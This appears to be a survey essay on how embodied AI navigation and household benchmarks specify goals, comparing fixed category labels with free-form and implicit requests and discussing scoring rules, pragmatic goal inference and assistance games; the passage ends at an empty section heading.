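# Free-form instructions and fixed goal categories in embodied AI benchmarks

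## How an embodied benchmark tells an agent what to do

Embodied AI is the study of agents that perceive and act through a body, either a physical robot or a simulated one moving through a 3D model of a building. Researchers compare these agents on benchmarks, which consist of a fixed set of trials, called episodes, and a rule for scoring them. Each episode places the agent in a scene and gives it a goal. Some benchmarks draw the goal from a list fixed in advance, so the agent receives a category name such as "chair" or a task number such as 17 of 50. Others use a free-form instruction, a sentence in ordinary language. A few recent benchmarks use implicit requests, which state a need without naming the object that would meet it.

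The instruction format determines how much the agent must do. An agent given "chair" must recognize a chair and get to it, while one given "the room feels stuffy" must also work out what the speaker wants, a step called intent inference.

### Two episodes in one apartment

Imagine an apartment with six chairs, and an electric fan in the bedroom.

The first episode follows the rules of object-goal navigation, or ObjectNav, in which the agent has to find any object of a given category in a building it has never seen. *ObjectNav Revisited* (Batra, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2020) set out those rules, and the Habitat Challenge, a yearly navigation contest in simulated buildings, adopted them. Each episode in the challenge specifies a scene, a starting position and heading, and one of 21 category labels, in this case "chair". The agent gets the label, color and depth images from its camera, and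 a reading of its own position, but no map. The episode file also lists the coordinates of every spot within 1 m of a chair where the agent could stand and have the chair in view if the camera turned the right way. Only the scoring program uses those coordinates. The agent issues a stop action when it judges that it has found a chair, and it succeeds if it has stopped on one of the listed spots, which can be near any of the six chairs.

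The second episode is of a kind that Qian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *IntentionNav*, write as a tuple:

$$e = (s, u, q_0, \mathcal{O}_s, o^*, c^*, p^*)$$

Here $s$ is the scene, $u$ the text of the request, $q_0$ the starting pose and $\mathcal{O}_s$ the list of objects in the scene. The last three entries give the target's identity, category and position. The agent receives $u$, color and depth images and its own pose, but none of the target entries. If the target is the fan, for example, the agent succeeds if it stops within 2 m of the fan and fails if it goes to the window instead, even though many people would consider the window a good answer.

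Qian and colleagues try to keep such cases out. They admit a request only if a single object in the scene fits it and the text doesn't name the target, and they checked half of their 500 requests by hand. The agent can't ask what the speaker meant. The scorer accepts any chair when the instruction is "chair", but it accepts only one object when the instruction is "The room feels stuffy", even though that request doesn't specify what kind of object to find.

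### What the agent receives and what the scorer checks

Both episodes have the same parts: a scene, a start, a goal specification (whatever the agent receives to indicate what it should achieve), a success rule, and usually a limit on time or steps. The goal specification and the success rule are easy to run together. Batra, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Rearrangement*, separate them with a little notation. Their report proposes a common task for the field, in which an agent must bring a room from a starting state $s_0$ into an acceptable end state. Write $S^*$ for the set of all end states the designer would accept. A function $\phi$ turns these into the goal specification $g$:

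$$g = \phi(s_0, S^*)$$

The agent has only $g$ and its sensor readings, while the experimenter can see $S^*$ and uses it for scoring. The same notation applies to navigation. In the chair episode, $S^*$ contains every state in which the agent stands on an approved spot near any chair, and $\phi$ outputs one word. In the other episode, $S^*$ contains the states in which the agent stands within a small disc of floor around one fan, and $\phi$ outputs a complaint about the air.

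An instruction can contain more detail than the success rule covers. Room-to-Room, an early benchmark for following directions through scans of real buildings, has instructions such as "Head upstairs and walk past the piano through an archway directly in front". Anderson, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Vision-and-Language Navigation*, paid crowd workers to write 21,567 of them, and told the workers that the robot need not follow the marked path, only reach its end. Success is also based on the end point, so an agent that never passes the piano and arrives by another door still succeeds. Similarly, in *TEACh* (2021), a benchmark of household agents that chat, the conversation is in ordinary language, while success depends on a list of object properties in a formal task language.

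The *Rearrangement* report also lists five forms that $g$ can take, which are useful for classifying later formats. A geometric goal gives coordinates for where an object should end up. An image goal is a picture of the finished room. A language goal describes the result in words ("move the chair to the right of the sofa"). An experience goal lets the agent look around the finished room beforehand, and the agent must later put things back as they were. A predicate goal is a set of conditions that a program can check, such as on(plate1, table1).

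Batra and colleagues point out that a picture or a sentence usually fits several end states. A picture leaves out whatever is out of view, and "to the right of the sofa" could mean many places on the floor. Predicates are exact, but people don't talk that way. Batra and colleagues therefore let the agent receive the goal in any of the five forms, and always score the result by the percentage of predicates that hold at the end. They concede that this gets difficult with free-form language, since even "on" means one thing for a cup on a table and another for a clock on a wall.

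### From a single word to a complaint

The simplest category goal is a label such as "chair". *HM3D-OVON* (Yokoyama, Ramrakhya and colleagues, 2024) has 379 categories, including "L-shaped couch", while the standard ObjectNav datasets had between 6 and 21. The way it splits the categories matters more than their number, because the agent has to get the meaning from the words. One test set replaces a label from training with a near-synonym ("sofa" for "couch"), and another uses categories unlike any in training. *EffiNav* (2026) highlights the pair "table lamp" and "lamp table" from the same benchmark, where word order determines which object to look for. *HM3D-OVON* describes these goals as free-form language, but "open-vocabulary label" is more exact because each goal is still the name of an object category, and any instance of it counts.

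Other formats specify one particular object. Some use a description, such as "Bring me the bottom picture that is next to the top of stairs" in *REVERIE* (2019), and others use a photograph. *GOAT-Bench* (2024) uses both, along with plain category labels. People often give much less detail when they have one object in mind. *GG-Nav* (2026) gives the example "Search for the chair", where the speaker means a particular chair but the apartment has six. Any of the six would satisfy ObjectNav's "find a chair", but here only one is right. Choosing among candidates that all fit the words is called disambiguation, and the agent in *GG-Nav* does it by asking questions.

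Other benchmarks give the agent instructions about what to do. Room-to-Room's directions describe a route. ALFRED, a benchmark of simulated chores, uses explicit household instructions. *Retrospectives on the Embodied AI Workshop* (Deitke, Batra and colleagues, 2022) quotes one about rinsing an egg and putting it in the microwave. *An Anatomy of Vision-Language-Action Models* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) says that ALFRED pairs a high-level goal of this sort with step-by-step instructions. A request from Qian and colleagues, "I need to rinse these ingredients", describes nearly the same activity but doesn't say where to go, so the agent has to work that out. Requests of this kind entered navigation research in 2023 under the name demand-driven navigation, mostly as descriptions of what an object should let a person do.

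### Sentences that work as labels

A goal can be written as a sentence without being a free-form instruction. If a benchmark puts each of the 21 Habitat labels into the template "find a ___", the agent receives 21 sentences, but it could learn the same behavior if the goals were just numbered 1 to 21.

The BEHAVIOR Challenge, a contest in simulated housework, is a real case of this. Its 2025 edition had 50 tasks. *RoboHarness* (2026) runs a robot on ten of them, identified by number and name ("turning on radio" is task 0), with one human-written prompt per task that stays the same in every instance. The contest's winners, Larchenko, Zarin and Karnatak (2025), started from a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot movements. In *Task adaptation of Vision-Language-Action model*, they replaced the text input with 50 learned vectors, one per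 task. They reasoned that, because training and evaluation used the same 50 tasks, the robot would never meet a new task described in words.

The 2026 edition has 100 tasks. In *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks*, Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues (2026) kept the design for their learned model. They write that "the prompt is never tokenized", so the words never enter the model. (They gave 14 tasks to a separate agent built on the language model GPT-6 Astra.) They used the task names for the learned model only before training, to help choose starting vectors for new tasks. For freezing fruit, for example, they averaged the vectors of similar old tasks, including freezing pies, which they found partly by comparing names.

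A quick check for whether a benchmark requires language is whether the task would get harder for a trained agent if a number replaced each instruction. The BEHAVIOR Challenge would not get harder, but HM3D-OVON would on its unseen categories, because a number that never occurred in training gives the agent no information. This check doesn't show whether a given model uses the sentences it receives, which takes an experiment to find out.

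### Success rate and SPL

Nearly all of these benchmarks report a success rate, the share of episodes in which the agent meets the success rule. In navigation, the agent usually has to be close enough to the goal and declare that it has finished. Anderson, Chang and colleagues (2018) argued in *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents* that agents should have to make this declaration because they may otherwise stumble on the goal without recognizing it. The maximum distance allowed is 0.2 m in the contest Deitke and colleagues describe for reaching a set of coordinates, 1 m in HM3D-OVON and 2 m in IntentionNav. Widening the radius in IntentionNav from 1 m to 3 m raises average success from 12% to 35%.

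Success rate ignores how long the agent took. Anderson and colleagues therefore proposed SPL, success weighted by path length. It is the average, over all episodes, of this score:

$$\text{score}_i = S_i \times \min\left(1, \frac{\ell_i}{p_i}\right)$$

For episode $i$, $S_i$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, $\ell_i$ is the length of the shortest path from the start to the goal, and $p_i$ is the length of the path the agent took. Suppose that in the first episode the nearest chair is 6 m away and the agent walks 8 m before stopping beside it. That episode contributes 6/8, or 0.75. In the second episode, the fan is 10 m away and the agent walks 25 m, looking into other rooms, before it stops there, so the episode contributes 10/25, or 0.40. The success rate is 100% and the SPL is (0.75 + 0.40)/2 = 0.575. If the agent had stopped at the window, too far from the fan, the success rate would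 be 50% and the SPL would be 0.375.

For a category goal, $\ell_i$ is the shortest path to the nearest instance, so an agent that starts near one chair and stops at a distant one succeeds with a low SPL. *StopWatch* (2026) objects more basically that the shortest path assumes an agent that already knows where the goal is, which no agent does in a task that requires search. It proposes reporting a second score, with $\ell_i$ replaced by the path length of an expert program that explores the same building systematically. The objection is probably stronger for implicit requests, where the agent may need to look at several objects before it can tell which one the speaker meant. SPL penalizes the extra distance the agent travels to look at them, but it doesn't count the questions the agent asks, because asking one adds nothing to the path.

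The BEHAVIOR Challenge scores each episode of a household task by the fraction of goal predicates that hold at the end, so an agent that satisfies three of four scores 0.75.

### Ten benchmarks side by side

Benchmarks also differ in whether the agent may ask for help. The survey *Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2022) describes two 2019 benchmarks, VNLA and HANNA, in which an agent looking for an object could signal for help and receive a subtask. Newer benchmarks let the agent ask actual questions, which a simulated user answers. The simulated user is a program that knows the intended goal and stands in for a person. *SAIN* (2026) tests a robot on one of these benchmarks, VL-LN, where the agent starts from an ambiguous category and must find one particular instance. *Ask When It Pays* (2026) starts from goals like "Find a laptop", adds other objects of the same category as distractors,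 and assigns a penalty to each type of question.

| Benchmark | Year | What the agent receives | Does it name the goal? | May the agent ask? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room-to-Room | 2017 | Route instruction | Describes the end point | No | Anderson and colleagues |
| REVERIE | 2019 | Description of one object | Yes | No | *REVERIE* |
| VNLA | 2019 | Instruction to find an object | Yes | Yes, by help signal | *Vision-and-Language Navigation* |
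| Habitat ObjectNav | 2020 | One of 21 labels | Yes | No | Batra and colleagues |
| ALFRED | 2020 | Household instruction with steps | Yes | No | Deitke and colleagues |
| HM3D-OVON | 2024 | Open-vocabulary label | Yes | No | Yokoyama and colleagues |
| GOAT-Bench | 2024 | Label, description or image | Yes, or shows it | No | *GOAT-Bench* |
| BEHAVIOR Challenge | 2025–26 | One of 50, later 100, tasks | Yes | No | Larchenko and colleagues |
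| Instance search with priced questions | 2026 | Category, with one instance intended | Category only | Yes, at a cost | *Ask When It Pays* |
| IntentionNav | 2026 | Implicit request | No | No | Qian and colleagues |

None of the ten benchmarks both leaves the goal unnamed and lets the agent ask questions. When the agent can ask, it already knows what kind of object it wants, such as a laptop, and has to find out which one. IntentionNav leaves the goal unnamed and does not allow questions, although its simulator supports them. Its scenes come from *VLNVerse* (2025), a platform with a dialogue setting in which the agent can question a language model.

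Scores from different rows are hard to compare. In *Beyond Isolation*, Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026) criticize the field for testing each navigation skill on its own benchmark, with routes on Room-to-Room and objects on HM3D-OVON. They built composite instructions that chain several kinds of goal in one episode. The separate benchmarks also differ in their buildings, robots, step limits and success radii. If an agent does well on "chair" in one and badly on "the room feels stuffy" in another, the wording of the goal is only one of several possible causes. Isolating its effect requires an experiment that changes the goal specification but keeps the scene and target the same.

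## The case for fixed goal categories and the case for free-form instructions

The 21 labels of the Habitat Challenge came out of an effort to make results comparable. By 2020 several groups were running experiments under the name ObjectNav, but they disagreed on what counted as success, what the robot could sense and do, and what kind of building it should search. Batra and colleagues, a working group from several institutions, published recommendations on these points in *ObjectNav Revisited*. The paper opens with a free-form request, in which someone asks a home robot to check whether a laptop is on the desk and, if it is, to bring it over. A robot would need language, memory and planning to do this, as well as the ability to find the laptop, but the group made "find laptop" the whole task.

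### Why the working group wanted a fixed list

The group recommends that designers choose the object classes in advance and leave out open-world recognition, the ability to recognize kinds of object outside the list, "at least initially". The goal should be a class ("find a chair") rather than a particular object ("find this specific chair"), because the group wanted to measure how well agents recognize and reach common objects in general. The benchmark should also score the search separately from anything the robot does afterwards. A robot that fails to bring the laptop may have dropped it, misunderstood the request or looked in the wrong room, and a single score for the whole errand would not distinguish these failures.

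The group's document also describes how two contests chose their goal categories. Habitat's organizers began with 40 categories that annotators had labeled in scans of real buildings, then removed those that are hard to define visually, such as doorways, windows and walls. The remaining 21 categories had an average of almost 400 labeled examples each in the training buildings. RoboTHOR, a set of simulated apartments, some of which also exist as physical rooms, had 43 categories. Its organizers used 12 of the 14 that occur in every apartment and left out very small objects such as remote controls.

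### Four conditions that a program can check

Under the group's rules, an agent succeeds if it meets four conditions when it stops.

| Condition | What has to be true | What the scorer needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Intentionality | The agent issues a stop action | The agent's actions |
| Validity | The robot's body fits in the place where it stands | The floor plan and the robot's size |
| Proximity | The agent is within a set distance of the object's surface, 1 m to begin with | The position and extent of every object that counts |
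| Visibility | The object is in the camera's view, if only by one pixel | The same, plus the camera's position and angle |

Proximity and visibility depend on the goal, unlike intentionality and validity, and a fixed goal category lets the designers settle both before any agent runs. Every chair in the scans already has a label, so a program can draw a box around each one and use it to compute the approved stopping spots. The designers drop any chair with no approved stopping spot.

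The same procedure can't start from "the room feels stuffy", because the request doesn't name the objects to draw boxes around. Someone has to decide whether the fan, the window, and the air conditioner in the hall count. With free-form requests, a designer has to make such a decision for each request rather than once for each class, and reasonable people will disagree about some of these decisions.

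In *Rearrangement*, Batra and a larger group of colleagues similarly warn that a goal given in words "will require care in evaluation" because language is "typically underspecified". They credit shared, clearly defined tasks with much of the progress in computer vision and language processing, and want the same for embodied AI.

Later work confirmed the warning. GOAT-Bench used a vision-language model to write descriptions that were each meant to identify one object. *LangMap* (Miao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) inspected the descriptions in ten GOAT-Bench scenes, about 30% of the evaluation set, and found that 9.9% contained errors and another 29.9% were ambiguous, making 39.8% faulty in total. An agent that goes to the wrong object fails the episode, even if that object also matches an ambiguous description.

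Miao and colleagues wrote their own descriptions instead. Seven researchers spent about 630 person-hours on this and revised about 23% of the first drafts, mostly because the text didn't single out its target. An independent audit found that 92.5% of the finished descriptions were correct and unique. In *LangNavBench*, Raychaudhuri, Cancelli and colleagues (2025) report similar faults in GOAT-Bench. They had GPT-4 turn each object's known attributes into a sentence, then checked every sentence by hand. Careful work can therefore fix most of the problem, though it hardly arises in benchmarks that use class labels.

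*Intelligent Automation for Embodied Benchmark Construction* (2026), a survey, describes conceptual control as the main strength of specifying tasks and success criteria by hand, and considers it especially important for ambiguous instructions. This supports careful design more than short category lists, since the survey counts Room-to-Room, which uses free-form directions, among the hand-designed benchmarks. *EffiNav* makes a more direct case for keeping a short list of goal categories. It tests one navigation method on both the older six-category dataset and HM3D-OVON. The older dataset puts more weight on navigation, while HM3D-OVON puts more on coping with many categories and includes some easy searches, for goals such as a fireplace or a window frame. *EffiNav* concludes that a fair assessment needs both datasets.

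### What a short list leaves out

The case for free-form instructions starts with an observation by Qian and colleagues that people rarely express a need as an object label. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) had already argued in *Find What You Want*, which proposed demand-driven navigation, that a named goal works only if the user knows the object's name and the object is there. Both conditions hold in simulators because designers can pick goals from the scene's inventory, but a guest in a friend's house can't count on either. If the guest asks for a bottle of water and the house has none, an agent that stops at the tea on the counter fails under ObjectNav rules, even though tea would have met the need.

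Wang and colleagues describe a guest who has a need, thinks of an object that would meet it, and asks for that object. They propose skipping the middle step and telling the agent the need itself, such as "I am thirsty". Scoring this requires an answer key, so they had GPT-3 match requests with objects that occur in their scenes, and corrected the results by hand. The key has about 2,600 entries. The entry for "I am thirsty" contains water, tea and apple juice, and the agent may go to any of them.

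A short list also omits most of what people own. Gadre, Wortsman and colleagues, in *CoWs on PASTURE*, made this argument in 2023 with the example of a toy airplane lost in a kindergarten classroom. None of six widely used datasets had a label for it, including Habitat, RoboTHOR and four large image collections. Their benchmark, PASTURE, adds 12 unusual objects to each RoboTHOR room, among them a tie-dye surfboard and a wicker basket shaped like a llama. It has seven kinds of task:

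- finding an unusual object by name;
- finding an object from its appearance ("small, red apple"), or from its surroundings ("house plant on a dresser near a spray bottle");
- the same two tasks with a distractor, a second object of the same class, in the room;
- finding a hidden object ("mug under the bed"), with or without a visible distractor.

Each kind has 12 goals, 15 rooms and two starting points, for a total of 2,520 episodes. Gadre and colleagues tested agents that had no navigation training. Such an agent walks to the edges of its map to see more of the room, while an off-the-shelf recognition model looks for whatever the text describes. The best agent found unusual objects in 32.8% of episodes, compared with 26.7% for the ordinary RoboTHOR categories. When given a description of an object's appearance, it succeeded in 26.4% of episodes, falling to 19.4% with a distractor in the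 room. It found hidden objects in only 14.4% of episodes when a visible distractor was present. Of what the fixed list had left out, rare names were therefore easier for the agent than the distinctions people draw between two things of the same kind.

In the PASTURE results, an agent with supervised training for the RoboTHOR categories succeeded in 66.4% of the ordinary episodes, far above 26.7%, but it could not run the PASTURE tasks without modification. Supporters of fixed lists can point out how much progress a stable target makes possible. Critics can reply that much of this progress depends on the fixed list, since a team that knows every goal in advance can build its system around them, as the BEHAVIOR Challenge winners did when they replaced the text with task numbers.

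HM3D-OVON (2024) measured this dependence more closely. Yokoyama and colleagues argue that a short list of categories can't show whether an agent can handle categories it never trained on. When they moved from trained categories to synonyms and unseen categories, the success rate of their best end-to-end agent, which was trained to turn camera images into movements, fell by 11.9% to 23.0%. The success rate of a modular agent, which combined a map with an off-the-shelf object detector, stayed between 32.4% and 35.2% on all three test sets. Adding a detector to the end-to-end agent also recovered much of its loss. The detector had learned its vocabulary separately, from images, so an agent can do well on new labels without learning anything new about searching.

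Even 379 categories leave gaps. Yokoyama and colleagues introduce their task with the request "find my keys on the L-shaped couch", but they include an object only if it can fill at least 5% of the robot's view from within 1 m, which a bunch of keys would probably not do. By Miao and colleagues' measure, small objects make up 4.2% of the goals in HM3D-OVON and 22.2% in LangMap.

### What designers have argued since 2025

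More recent criticism is less about the number of categories than about what a category goal tests. Miao and colleagues argue that it tests perception and detection more than reasoning. LangMap therefore specifies goals at four levels: any armchair in the building, an armchair in a bedroom, an armchair in the bedroom with a geometric rug, and the armchair beside the bed and balcony. Raychaudhuri and colleagues point out that people seldom dictate a route, as Room-to-Room instructions do, and usually just name what they want, as in "bring me the blue mug on the bedside table". The descriptions these researchers use range from "candle" to one particular candle on a nightstand. When several objects fit, any of them counts.

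Both benchmarks still name the object but add detail, which is useful only if the scene contains something that could be confused with the target. In *InstructMove*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) build a benchmark for robot arms around this point. If only one object on a table is worth picking up, a robot can succeed without reading the instruction, which then serves only as a "task identifier". They therefore require every episode to offer at least two feasible actions, only one of which fits the instruction. In their category task, the target lies among five objects of other kinds, so a robot choosing at random would be right one time in six. The odds are one in three in the attribute task and one in two in the spatial task.

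Zhao and colleagues' argument applies to both fixed categories and free-form instructions. It does not favor freer wording, since they write their own instructions from templates, such as "grasp the" followed by a description. A category label matters in an ObjectNav building that contains a bed, a sink and a chair, but even a long conversational request would not matter in a room with only one plausible target.

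In *VagueBench*, Qu, Fu and colleagues (2026) criticize existing free-form instructions as too explicit. People leave out what the listener can fill in, but instructions in benchmarks such as ALFRED tend to include it. Qu and colleagues shortened ALFRED's instructions, for example from "heat up the bread with the microwave" to "heat the bread", and the agents they tested did worse on the short versions. If this criticism is right, a benchmark can use ordinary sentences throughout and still spare the agent much of the inference needed to understand ordinary speech.

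### Is a free-form benchmark just the old one with a parser?

A skeptic can accept all of this and still see no need for a new kind of navigation benchmark. Language models are good at turning requests into object names. If one reads "the room feels stuffy" and outputs "fan", an ordinary ObjectNav agent can search for the fan. Researchers could then test the translation on text alone, which takes much less compute than running a simulator, and keep testing the search on fixed classes. The working group separated the search from what comes after it, and this argument extends the same reasoning to what comes before. In *Rearrangement*, Batra and colleagues similarly mention converting a language goal into predicates that a program can check.

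In 2023, Wang and colleagues asked GPT-3 which objects would meet each need and passed the answers to two existing navigation agents, VTN, which works from a closed list of categories, and ZSON, which accepts open vocabulary. With new requests in new scenes, VTN reached a suitable object in 0.9% of episodes and ZSON in 3.2%. An agent that moved at random succeeded in 3.5%, and the method Wang and colleagues designed for the task succeeded in 16.1%. They think VTN and ZSON probably did poorly because GPT-3 often named objects that weren't in the building, so the agents searched for things they couldn't find.

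This result is weaker evidence against the parser than it looks. ZSON did about as badly, at 3.5%, when it received the original request, so the translation can't be the main cause of its failure. VTN's results are stronger evidence, since it reached 6.6% with the original request. But both agents did poorly with or without the translation, and language models have improved enormously since GPT-3. The objection therefore needs an answer that would hold even with a good parser.

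One way to find that answer is to ask what the right label depends on. Write $u$ for the request, $s$ for the scene, $h$ for the person speaking and $c^*$ for the category that the person would accept. The skeptic assumes that the words are enough:

$$c^* = f(u)$$

Some free-form requests can be matched to a goal category from their text alone. "I need to rinse these ingredients" means a sink in nearly any home, and a model can work that out before the agent moves. For such requests the skeptic is right, and the free-form benchmark adds a test of language understanding to ObjectNav. Other requests have the form $f(u, s)$ or $f(u, s, h)$, so a parser given only $u$ lacks part of the input, however capable it is.

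Suppose 100 apartments each get the request about stuffy air, and the right answer is a fan in 60 of them and an air conditioner in the other 40, which have no fan. A parser that has to choose one label from the text alone can be right in at most 60 apartments. It could instead output both labels, with the fan first, but then the agent has to decide how much of the apartment to search before it stops looking for a fan. That decision is part of the exploration, which the skeptic wanted to test separately.

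A correct label can also leave out information the agent needs. In PASTURE's "mug under the bed" episodes with a distractor, a parser that outputs "mug" sends the agent to the wrong mug, the one in plain view. The skeptic can have the parser output a structured condition instead, such as under(mug, bed). This keeps the information, but the goal is no longer an entry from a short list of classes, and the agent still has to find which mug and bed satisfy the condition.

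Dependence on the speaker is harder to remove. *CogDDN* (2025), a system for demand-driven navigation, discusses someone who wants something to hold flowers in a home without a vase. A language model may suggest a mug, which *CogDDN* treats as a mistake, a less than ideal choice for a household. Yet Wang and colleagues give the same kind of substitution, tea for bottled water, as a reason for having the task. Whether a mug will do depends on the person with the flowers. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the user is the judge in real life, but their answer key doesn't vary by user, so it lists the same three drinks for everyone who is thirsty.

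Who makes the request can matter even when the object's category is known. *User-Centric Object Navigation* (2026) has 489 object categories and more than 22,600 habits that connect people with objects. The agent knows what to look for and uses the household's habits to work out where it might be. Information about habits raised success, and a parser could not have extracted it from the request alone.

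The skeptic's strongest remaining argument is that the parser could be given a camera and revise the label as the agent looks around. That may be how a good agent should work, but it concedes that a benchmark has to test interpretation and search together, because each now depends on the other. There is some evidence that interpretation is hard for current models. The three vision-language models that Qian and colleagues tested named the intended category in 48.3% of episodes. The true figure is probably somewhat higher, since the scorer accepts only one target and a limited set of synonyms for it. Search is also difficult on its own, since one of these models still failed in more than half of the episodes when it was told the target.

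The share of a benchmark that the skeptic can dismiss depends on its mix of requests. Designers could measure that share by asking a language model to name each target before it sees any of the scene, and reporting results separately for the requests it gets right. The way designers select requests probably affects the mix. Qian and colleagues had a model rate how well the target could be recovered from each request, and revised or replaced those with low ratings. This removes unfair requests, but it may also favor requests with one conventional answer, which a parser handles best.

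## Why an incomplete instruction turns the goal into something to infer

An agent can parse every word of a request correctly and still misidentify what the speaker wants. *Rearrangement* writes the goal specification as $g = \phi(s_0, S^*)$, where $s_0$ is the starting state and $S^*$ is the set of acceptable end states. The agent receives $g$ and must infer $S^*$. It can do so with certainty only if no other set of end states would have produced the same $g$.

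Write $W$ for the set of end states that fit the words in a given scene. With a category goal, $W$ and $S^*$ are the same. "Find a chair" fits every state in which the agent has reached a chair, and the scorer accepts all of them. "The room feels stuffy" fits states in which a fan is running, a window is open or an air purifier is on, but someone who hates street noise won't accept the open window. An instruction is underspecified when $S^*$ is only a part of $W$:

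$$S^* \subsetneq W$$

The agent then has to infer which part.

Even explicit instructions leave something out. Under the rules Batra and colleagues propose, an agent that moves a chair to the right of the sofa can score zero if it knocks over a lamp on the way, because the scorer applies a "do no harm" test that isn't in the instruction. They also expect an agent to know which objects it needs to "set the table for four" and where they go. Nearly everyone agrees that an agent shouldn't knock over lamps, so a designer can build that rule into every agent. Where people disagree, as they do about windows, the agent needs evidence about the particular speaker.

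### Why the choice of words is evidence

Bayes' rule describes how to combine that evidence. Let $\theta$ be what the speaker wants, $u$ the words and $o$ what the agent has observed so far:

$$P(\theta \mid u, o) = \frac{P(u \mid \theta, o)\,P(\theta \mid o)}{\sum_{\theta'} P(u \mid \theta', o)\,P(\theta' \mid o)}$$

The prior, $P(\theta \mid o)$, is how likely each goal was before the person spoke. It depends on the scene. For example, a person is more likely to want a window open in June than in January, and someone who knows the apartment has no fan won't have a goal that involves using one. The likelihood, $P(u \mid \theta, o)$, is the chance that a person with that goal would have used those words. The denominator adds up the product of the prior and the likelihood over every possible goal, so that the probabilities sum to 1.

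The denominator in Bayes' rule sums over every possible goal, and nobody can list them all. *Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) instead keeps a short list and has a language model play a person with each goal on it. The probability the model assigns to the user's words in each role serves as the likelihood. For example, "I'd like something sweet" should be more likely from someone who wants cocoa than from someone who wants noodles. The model also plays a person with no stated goal. If that person is the most likely source of the words, as with "I'd like something refreshing", the list is probably missing the real goal, and the program generates new candidates.

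People choose words with a listener in mind, and the theory of rational speech acts models how. If they instead picked at random among true descriptions of what they want, the likelihood would be very simple, and words would do little more than rule out the goals they don't fit. *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (Scontras, Tessler and Franke, 2021) explains the theory with three objects: a blue square, a blue circle and a green square. The speaker may use only one word, and says "blue".

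A literal listener rules out the green square and gives the other two 0.5 each. A listener who considers what else the speaker could have said gets further. Someone who meant the circle could have said "circle", which fits only one object. That makes it twice as useful as "blue", so in the simplest version of the model this speaker says "circle" two thirds of the time and "blue" one third. Someone who meant the blue square has no word that singles it out, and says "blue" half the time. With equal priors, the probability of the square is

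$$\frac{1/2}{1/2 + 1/3} = 0.6$$

and the circle gets 0.4. A strong prior can reverse this. Here the circle becomes the better guess once the listener considers it more than 1.5 times as likely as the square beforehand.

Frank and Goodman (2012), in *Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games*, tested the model by having people bet on which object a speaker meant. One group heard a real word such as "blue". Another was told only that the speaker had used an unknown word, and their bets measured the prior. The prior barely correlated with the bets of people who heard the real word (r = 0.19), but the prior multiplied by the model's likelihood correlated almost perfectly (r = 0.99). Part of that correlation comes from easy cases where the model predicts 0 or 100. Without them it is 0.87, which is still high for such a simple model.

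The same reasoning applies to the stuffy room. A person who specifically wanted the fan on could have said "turn on the fan", which is just as short. Complaining about the air instead is some evidence that they don't mind how the problem gets fixed, or that they don't know what the apartment has.

Leaving an object unnamed is a sign of indifference only if the speaker was free to name it. In IntentionNav, every request leaves the target unnamed, so the omission carries no information about the speaker. An agent that infers indifference, which would be sensible with a person, will be wrong because the scorer accepts only one object.

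A person's actions are also evidence of their goal. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) presents an assistant that combines a person's words with their actions. In one problem, a person asks for a red key when three are available, and the assistant works out which one from where the person is heading. In another, the person puts three plates on a table and asks for "the forks and knives", and the assistant has to infer that they want three of each. The table shows the average probability that the assistant gave to the true goal.

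| Evidence used | Key-and-door puzzles | Household tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Words and actions | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| Words only | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 0.25 |

No assistant could reach 1.00, because some problems leave several goals equally plausible. The tests are small, with 30 puzzles and 25 household problems, and the program could enumerate every goal. But the gap between the top two rows is large, and most embodied benchmarks provide only the words. *Unified Pragmatic Models for Generating and Following Instructions* had reported a related gain in 2017, when adding an explicit model of pragmatics helped programs follow and write multi-step instructions.

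### Assistance games

Bayes' rule produces a belief about the goal but doesn't determine how the agent should act on it. Researchers model that decision with assistance games. In these games, a person and an agent act in the same environment and receive the same reward, which depends on a goal that only the person knows. The agent therefore does well only if it learns enough about the goal to help.

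*A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) describes an early version of this inference problem. In one application, a desktop assistant watches someone click through folders and offers shortcuts without knowing which folder the person wants. Only the goal is hidden from the assistant. The person is treated as part of the environment, with a fixed pattern of behavior, and the assistant uses each click to infer the goal.

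In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) made the person a player too, with a reason to teach the robot. In their example, the person makes two items, which can be paperclips, staples or one of each. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ points and a staple $1 - \theta$. If $\theta$ is 0.52, someone working alone would make two paperclips, worth 1.04 points, because one of each is worth only 1. But a robot that started with no idea of $\theta$ would take two paperclips as a clear preference and make 90 more, worth 46.8, when 50 of each would be worth 50. The person does better to make one of each, which gives up 0.04 points but shows the robot that the two are about equally good.

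Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also prove that some optimal pair of strategies depends only on the current state and the robot's belief about $\theta$. The robot doesn't need to remember the whole history, because its belief summarizes what matters in it.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, show what goes wrong when a robot ignores that the person has a reason to teach it. A person and a robot are building one of two shapes from blocks. For shape A, the only good next move is to add a block at the side. For shape B, the side and the top are equally good. The person adds one at the side. A robot that assumes the person is just working on the shape treats this as weak evidence for A. If it was 25% confident in A before the move, it becomes 40% confident and still builds B. No move by the person can prevent this, however rational the robot takes the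 person to be. A robot that expects the person to be informative reasons that someone who wanted B would have added the block at the top, so it builds A. The same reasoning applies in the blue square example, with words in place of blocks.

Some researchers object that such a robot relies more on its assumptions, since not every user is trying to teach. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that the robot still responds more readily to the user's cues, which gives the user more control over the result.

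Exact solutions are rarely practical. Fern and colleagues prove that finding the best policy is PSPACE-complete even without randomness in the environment, so no efficient algorithm is known. Most later work used about ten possible goals or fewer. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant for a Minecraft building game with more than $10^{400}$ possible goals. Paired with a simulated person, the assistant built 27% of the target structure and cut the person's building actions from 200 to 158. But it learns the goal by watching someone build, so this is better evidence that inference can scale to many goals than that inference works from one short sentence.

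### Acting, asking and looking in the stuffy room

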